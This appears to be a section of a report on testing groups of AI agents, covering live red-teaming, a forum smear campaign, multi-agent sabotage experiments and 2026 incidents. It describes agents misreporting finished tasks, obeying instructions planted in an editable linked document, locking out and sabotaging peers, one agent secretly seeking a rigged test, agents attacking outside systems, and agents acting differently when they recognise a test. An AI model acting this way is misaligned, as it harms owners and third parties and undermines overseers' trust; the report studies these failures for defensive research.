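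Records are useful only if agents act on them. Some Stag Hunt players kept trusting a known liar, and the negotiators that Sarker and colleagues studied needed guidance before their trust scores helped much. Anthropic similarly concludes that its own models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests but often don't apply this unless prompted.

A court can also convict the wrong agent. The monitoring model in *Persuasion from Within* was more likely to accuse someone in an honest debate than to find the insider in an infiltrated one. Expelling the agents it accused would do more harm than good unless insiders were very common. A fishery court would have much better evidence because GovSim keeps a public record of catches.

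Deterrence also doesn't work on a bot that always defects. An institution has to exclude the bot or undo the damage it does, as the vote in the fishery did.

The simulated laboratory would be a good place to compare institutions with individual caution. One team could receive the written warning, while another could keep a shared record of who sent which instructions and what happened as a result, and have the power to suspend a member. Scoring both teams on robustness, cooperation and the amount of research completed would show whether the record protects the laboratory without making its agents refuse harmless requests.

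## How these tests relate to red-teaming of deployed agents

The laboratory, the lake and the orchard are environments that researchers built for testing. Red-teamers instead attack a system that people already use, or soon will, to find its failures before somebody else does. Both methods expose AI agents to hostile behaviour, but red-teaming shows whether an attack can succeed, while these tests measure how much cooperation is lost.

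### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six working agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They operated day and night on their own virtual machines, using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a memory, tools and messaging. The agents had owners, email accounts and access to a chat server, and they could rewrite their own instructions.

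Many attacks worked. Agents generally did what strangers asked as long as the request looked harmless, and one handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking. Another refused to reveal its owner's Social Security number, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it. An agent that had recognised an impostor in one chat channel accepted the same impostor as its owner in a new channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation. Agents also reported finishing jobs they had not finished. One said it had deleted a secret, but its owner found the email containing the secret still in the mailbox.

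Other attacks failed. Agents refused to forge the sender of an email, to tamper with stored messages, and to broadcast a malicious message to other agents. Two agents also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked the story by asking the account the thief was supposed to control, and a real thief would have given the same reassuring answer.

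One case resembles the planted adversaries in the simulations. An agent called Ash agreed to write a set of rules for the chat server with a researcher, and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being told to. In most simulations, the experimenters choose the adversaries at the start, but Ash was an ordinary agent that became one, and the researcher could give it new instructions for as long as it kept the link.

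Agents also helped protect one another. When a researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two then discussed the request. Doug warned that it was part of a pattern, and Mira promised to refuse in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's memory files. Vaid's coding experiments showed that a colleague's warning can change what agents do next, but it is unclear from this case whether they will remember the warning.

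The tests used a fairly unprotected system. OpenClaw's developers advise against letting several people use one agent and against giving untrusted people direct access to its chat channels. Shapira and colleagues did both, and also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access. Some of the attacks might not have worked on agents whose owners followed the advice.

### Successful attacks and average losses

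The table compares this study with a typical simulation, such as a fishery with one greedy outsider.

| | *Agents of Chaos* | Simulation with a planted adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | People who change their approach when it fails | An agent with a fixed script, goal or trained policy |
| How long | Until the attack works or the attacker gives up | The whole run |
| What counts as a result | A harmful action | The group's welfare, survival or accuracy |
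| Reference run | None | The same group without the adversary, in the better studies |
| What the result supports | This failure can happen in this system | This adversary causes about this much loss in this set-up |

The same agent can look safe or unsafe depending on the attacker. Suppose a trick works on an agent 5% of the time. A simulation that tries it once in each of 100 runs will record about five failures. A person who can try it twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64), and someone who learns from each refusal should do better. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one found a way. Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate the agents' failure rate, and it cannot be calculated from their cases because they did not record every failed attempt.

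Refusals are also weaker evidence than they look. In one test, an agent turned down more than 14 variations of a request that used fake signs of authority. If the attempts were independent, a trick that works 19% of the time would still fail 14 times in a row in about one test in twenty.

The red team also learned little about lasting damage, because it usually stopped once an attack had worked. One researcher sent an agent large emails until the mail server failed after the tenth, then ended the test. This showed the weakness, but not how a group would cope if the emails kept coming. Repetition matters in the lake too, since it recovers easily from one large catch but can be emptied by the same catch every round.

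An incident during the study shows why a reference run is useful. The owner of two agents thought they had fallen into an endless conversation and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Leaving the agents alone would have shown whether they kept talking without prompting. When the researchers told two agents to respond to each other, the agents ended the exchange themselves after about an hour.

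Simulations have limits too. A greedy fisher can take too many fish, but it cannot impersonate another fisher or rewrite that fisher's instructions. Simulations also usually leave out the agents' owners. In one of the live cases, a researcher spent more than an hour blaming Ash for a breach of privacy, until Ash had repeatedly promised to leave the server. The owner then told Ash to stay, and it agreed at once. A simulation without owners would have recorded the promise to leave as the final result.

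*X-AgentRed* (2026) falls between the two methods. An attacker running on Claude Opus 4.8 probes AI assistants in a simulated world of 30 online services and 914 tools. It creates 250 scenarios for each of four target models, and each model's score is the share of its scenarios that end in confirmed harm. Unlike *Agents of Chaos*, this gives a rate, but a more skilled attacker would raise the rate even if the target stayed the same. The test also covers only harm done by one user's assistant, so it does not measure how well a population of agents withstands attack.

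### Attacks that need a network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a much larger group. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, shared an internal platform with a forum, private messages and a marketplace. They voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

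In one attack, the testers got an agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted it wrote 108 of them, and other agents invented evidence against the accused. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The previous section described reputation and voting as ways to deal with offenders, but here they helped the attacker and punished an honest dissenter. The evidence may explain the difference, since GovSim has a public record of catches, whereas many agents on Microsoft's platform accepted the accusation because others had repeated it. In another test, the attackers used three accounts that vouched for one another. When agents tried to verify a false story from one account, they asked the other two, which confirmed it.

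Most of the harm in the smear campaign came from agents that the testers had not set up to do harm, so a red team that recorded only whether the first agent posted the accusation would have missed most of it. Ordinary agents also added to the damage in some of Kulshreshtha and colleagues' fisheries.

A few agents also began to warn others without being told to. One wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports that new agents picked up these norms before encountering any of the attacks, which suggests that the discussion itself had an effect. Running the platform again without the manifesto would show how large that effect was.

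### Turning findings into experiments

The smear campaign would be easy to simulate with three versions of the forum. In the first, nobody makes an accusation. In the second, a planted agent falsely accuses an honest member. In the third, it truthfully accuses a member that cheats. The experimenters would run each version many times and record what the accused member and the whole group earned in the marketplace. The third version is necessary because a group that ignored every accusation would withstand any smear but would never exclude a real cheat.

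Such a test could then run on every new model. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) argues for this because red-teaming often happens in separate episodes, and developers may not try the same attack on later versions. But a model that passes a fixed test may be vulnerable to other attacks. In the StarCraft battles, teams trained against one attack still lost most of their battles under another. If developers train a model to pass the smear test, a high score may show only that it recognises that smear. Red teams still have to look for new attacks, and simulations can keep some of red-teaming's flexibility by letting a model revise the adversary's messages as it goes, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues did.

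Simulations can also help a red team choose which agents to test first. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, stubborn minorities were far more effective in the best-connected positions, so testers who have time to examine only a few agents should start with those that have the most contacts. The Stag Hunt experiments suggest another test: repeatedly break small, harmless promises to a live agent and check whether it still relies on the next one. This would show whether the weakness persists in an agent with a longer memory, an owner and real work to do.

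### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic based one of its experiments on a problem seen in deployment that involved no attacker. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and each started with no information about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, stopping each other's programs, locking each other's accounts and disguising their own code. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

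- Force, where one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity, where all but one gave up.
- Truce, where all of them agreed on how to end the conflict.
- Not settled within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made peace often worked out that the others just had different orders. They then removed their sabotage, apologised and asked for a person to decide.

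The final outcome can hide earlier harm. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so the 98% figure does not mean that Mythos 5 agents rarely used sabotage. A score like cooperative resilience, which averages over the whole run, would include the time and work lost before the truce.

Some truces also had little to do with what the users wanted. The three orders could not all be carried out, so the safest course was to stop and ask the users, since the decision was theirs. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their orders. One agent had privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

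Each agent saw the other two repeatedly undo its work, so it reasonably but wrongly suspected them of being persistent adversaries. Such mistakes are another possible drawback of teaching agents to guard against saboteurs, since an agent that is quick to defend itself may start a fight with one that simply has different instructions. Repeating the test with agents that are told one another's orders at the start would show how much of the conflict came from this misunderstanding.

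### What single-agent tests leave out

Testing one agent alone with one of these orders could not have revealed the problem, because the agent would have had nobody to fight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that agents may each pass their own tests and still fail as a group. It recommends putting the agents together as they will be deployed, in a controlled copy of their surroundings, and letting them interact for many rounds.

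More single-agent testing cannot show how likely agents are to fail together. As a simplified example, suppose an agent makes a certain bad decision 5% of the time. If ten such agents decide independently, the chance that six or more make it together is about three in a million. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 5%. Testing one agent gives the same 5% rate in both cases.

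Copies of a model often behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of their code. In another, agents shared a queue for computing jobs and checked it so often that they flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents overused this commons even though no adversary had been planted among them. A single agent with the same habit would have done much less damage.

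Two incidents in July 2026 showed that evaluations of individual agents can miss group behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents communicated, influenced one another and attacked outside systems, although the company had intended to keep them separate. An independent review by the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. Anderson adds that agents in that test coordinated across separate runs.

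These incidents show that agents tested separately can end up acting as a group, but not how much worse the group made each agent. Anderson points out that the OpenAI agents probably found the shared messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most exposed to their peers were also the most likely to misbehave anyway. An experiment could separate peer influence from this existing tendency by randomly assigning which agents see such messages, as Vaid did with the planted cheats.

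### Do results from simulations carry over?

System-level tests are useful only if agents behave in them roughly as they would elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, gives several reasons to doubt that they do. One is that games such as the prisoner's dilemma are too simple to predict what happens in a real market or workplace. But making them more realistic makes it harder to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or failed to understand the task.

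This is a strong objection to carrying over exact numbers. One greedy fisher halved the life of a simulated lake, but that is no reason to expect a company's agents to lose half their output. The objection is weaker against findings about how harm spreads. Ordinary agents added to the original damage in the fishery, in Vaid's coding teams and on Microsoft's platform. Because these settings have little else in common, the pattern is more credible than any one of the measurements.

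Small changes in wording are a more serious problem, because they can change the result within the same game. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence about how the team accepted code made cheating much more common. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

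That finding doesn't mean the original test was a hundred times too pessimistic, because a simulation needs the instructions and safeguards of the particular place where the agents will work. A test with the normal protections would have better estimated the risk in ChatGPT, but it would have badly underestimated the danger in the evaluation where the incident happened, because those protections were not running there.

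Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Their training data probably includes descriptions of the famous games, and a fishery with exactly five villagers does not look much like ordinary work. A model that recognises the test might cooperate because its behaviour may be graded, or overfish because the fish are not real. Live red-teaming has the same problem. When the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* posed as the owner, Doug and Mira both considered that the email might be a test.

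Experimenters can partly check whether agents recognize a test by presenting the same dilemma in several forms. GovSim does this with fishing, sheep grazing and river pollution. If agents limit their fishing but overgraze the pasture, their cooperation depends on the story as well as the incentives. But behaving the same way in all three would not rule out recognition, since agents might recognize all three as tests.

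Tilli's remaining objection is that language models are not very strategic, so an agent might cooperate only because it is too incompetent to exploit anyone. This applies to many of the older results, but less to newer models. The agents in Anthropic's experiment planned several moves ahead and pursued their orders for hours against active opposition. Their behaviour is better evidence about capable agents, though it also shows how quickly results from older models can become outdated.

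### Measuring agents' capabilities and tendencies

Tilli proposes studying the properties that produce cooperation instead of relying on whole scenarios. Researchers would first find out how a property affects a group, and then measure how strongly a given agent has it. Piatti and colleagues provide an example of the first step. They reminded agents what happens if everyone overuses the resource, which made the fish last longer.

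The proposal lists properties in five areas: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, social norms, and strategy. It also distinguishes capabilities from propensities. For example, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. Tests have to measure both, because a change in incentives or training could turn an unused ability into a habit.

This distinction helps explain some of the earlier results. Sarker and colleagues' negotiators and some of the Stag Hunt players could judge who was trustworthy but had only a weak tendency to act on that judgement. A test that reported only whether the group succeeded would not have separated the ability from the tendency.

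Studying one property at a time also makes it easier to use many tasks, including some that don't look like tests. Researchers could measure how well an agent spots broken promises in emails, business negotiations and code reviews. If it does well in all three, the result is less likely to depend on the wording of any one task.

But no list of individual properties can fully predict how a group will behave. In Passaro and colleagues' work, the same agents resisted or gave way to a minority depending on where the minority's members sat in the network. Microsoft's smear campaign also depended on the forum's votes and the visibility of popular posts. Tilli acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that the systems around agents matter too.

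The proposal therefore still uses simulations, but to test predictions. Suppose measurements show that one model is good at recognising cheats and willing to sanction them, while another recognises them but does nothing. Researchers could predict that the first model's fishery will survive a greedy outsider more often, provided the model has an effective sanction, and then run both simulations. If the prediction fails, either they have missed an important property or the rules of the fishery matter more than they thought. They would learn much less from a simulation that only measured how often each model's fishery survived.

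### What developers test and what guidance asks for

Tests of groups of agents are still rare in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In August 2026, eighteen months after Hammond and colleagues pointed out the gap, Anderson found only two exceptions: Vending-Bench Arena, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's summary of agentic safety tests for Opus 5 lists malicious use of coding and computer agents, influence operations and resistance to prompt injection. An attacker can use prompt injection to turn an ordinary agent into an adversary, but these tests do not measure whether the other members of a group would contain that agent, copy it or stop cooperating.

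In the card for its later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the July incidents. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Given the results from the simulated laboratory, it would be worth checking whether such training also makes agents refuse reasonable requests from colleagues.

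*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as particularly difficult when several agents are involved and lists it as a problem that needs research. It does not oblige developers to run any tests. The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agents' identity, authorisation and security. Better identity checks would have helped against the person who posed as Ash's owner, but less against the smear on Microsoft's platform, because a genuine agent with a good reputation posted the accusation.
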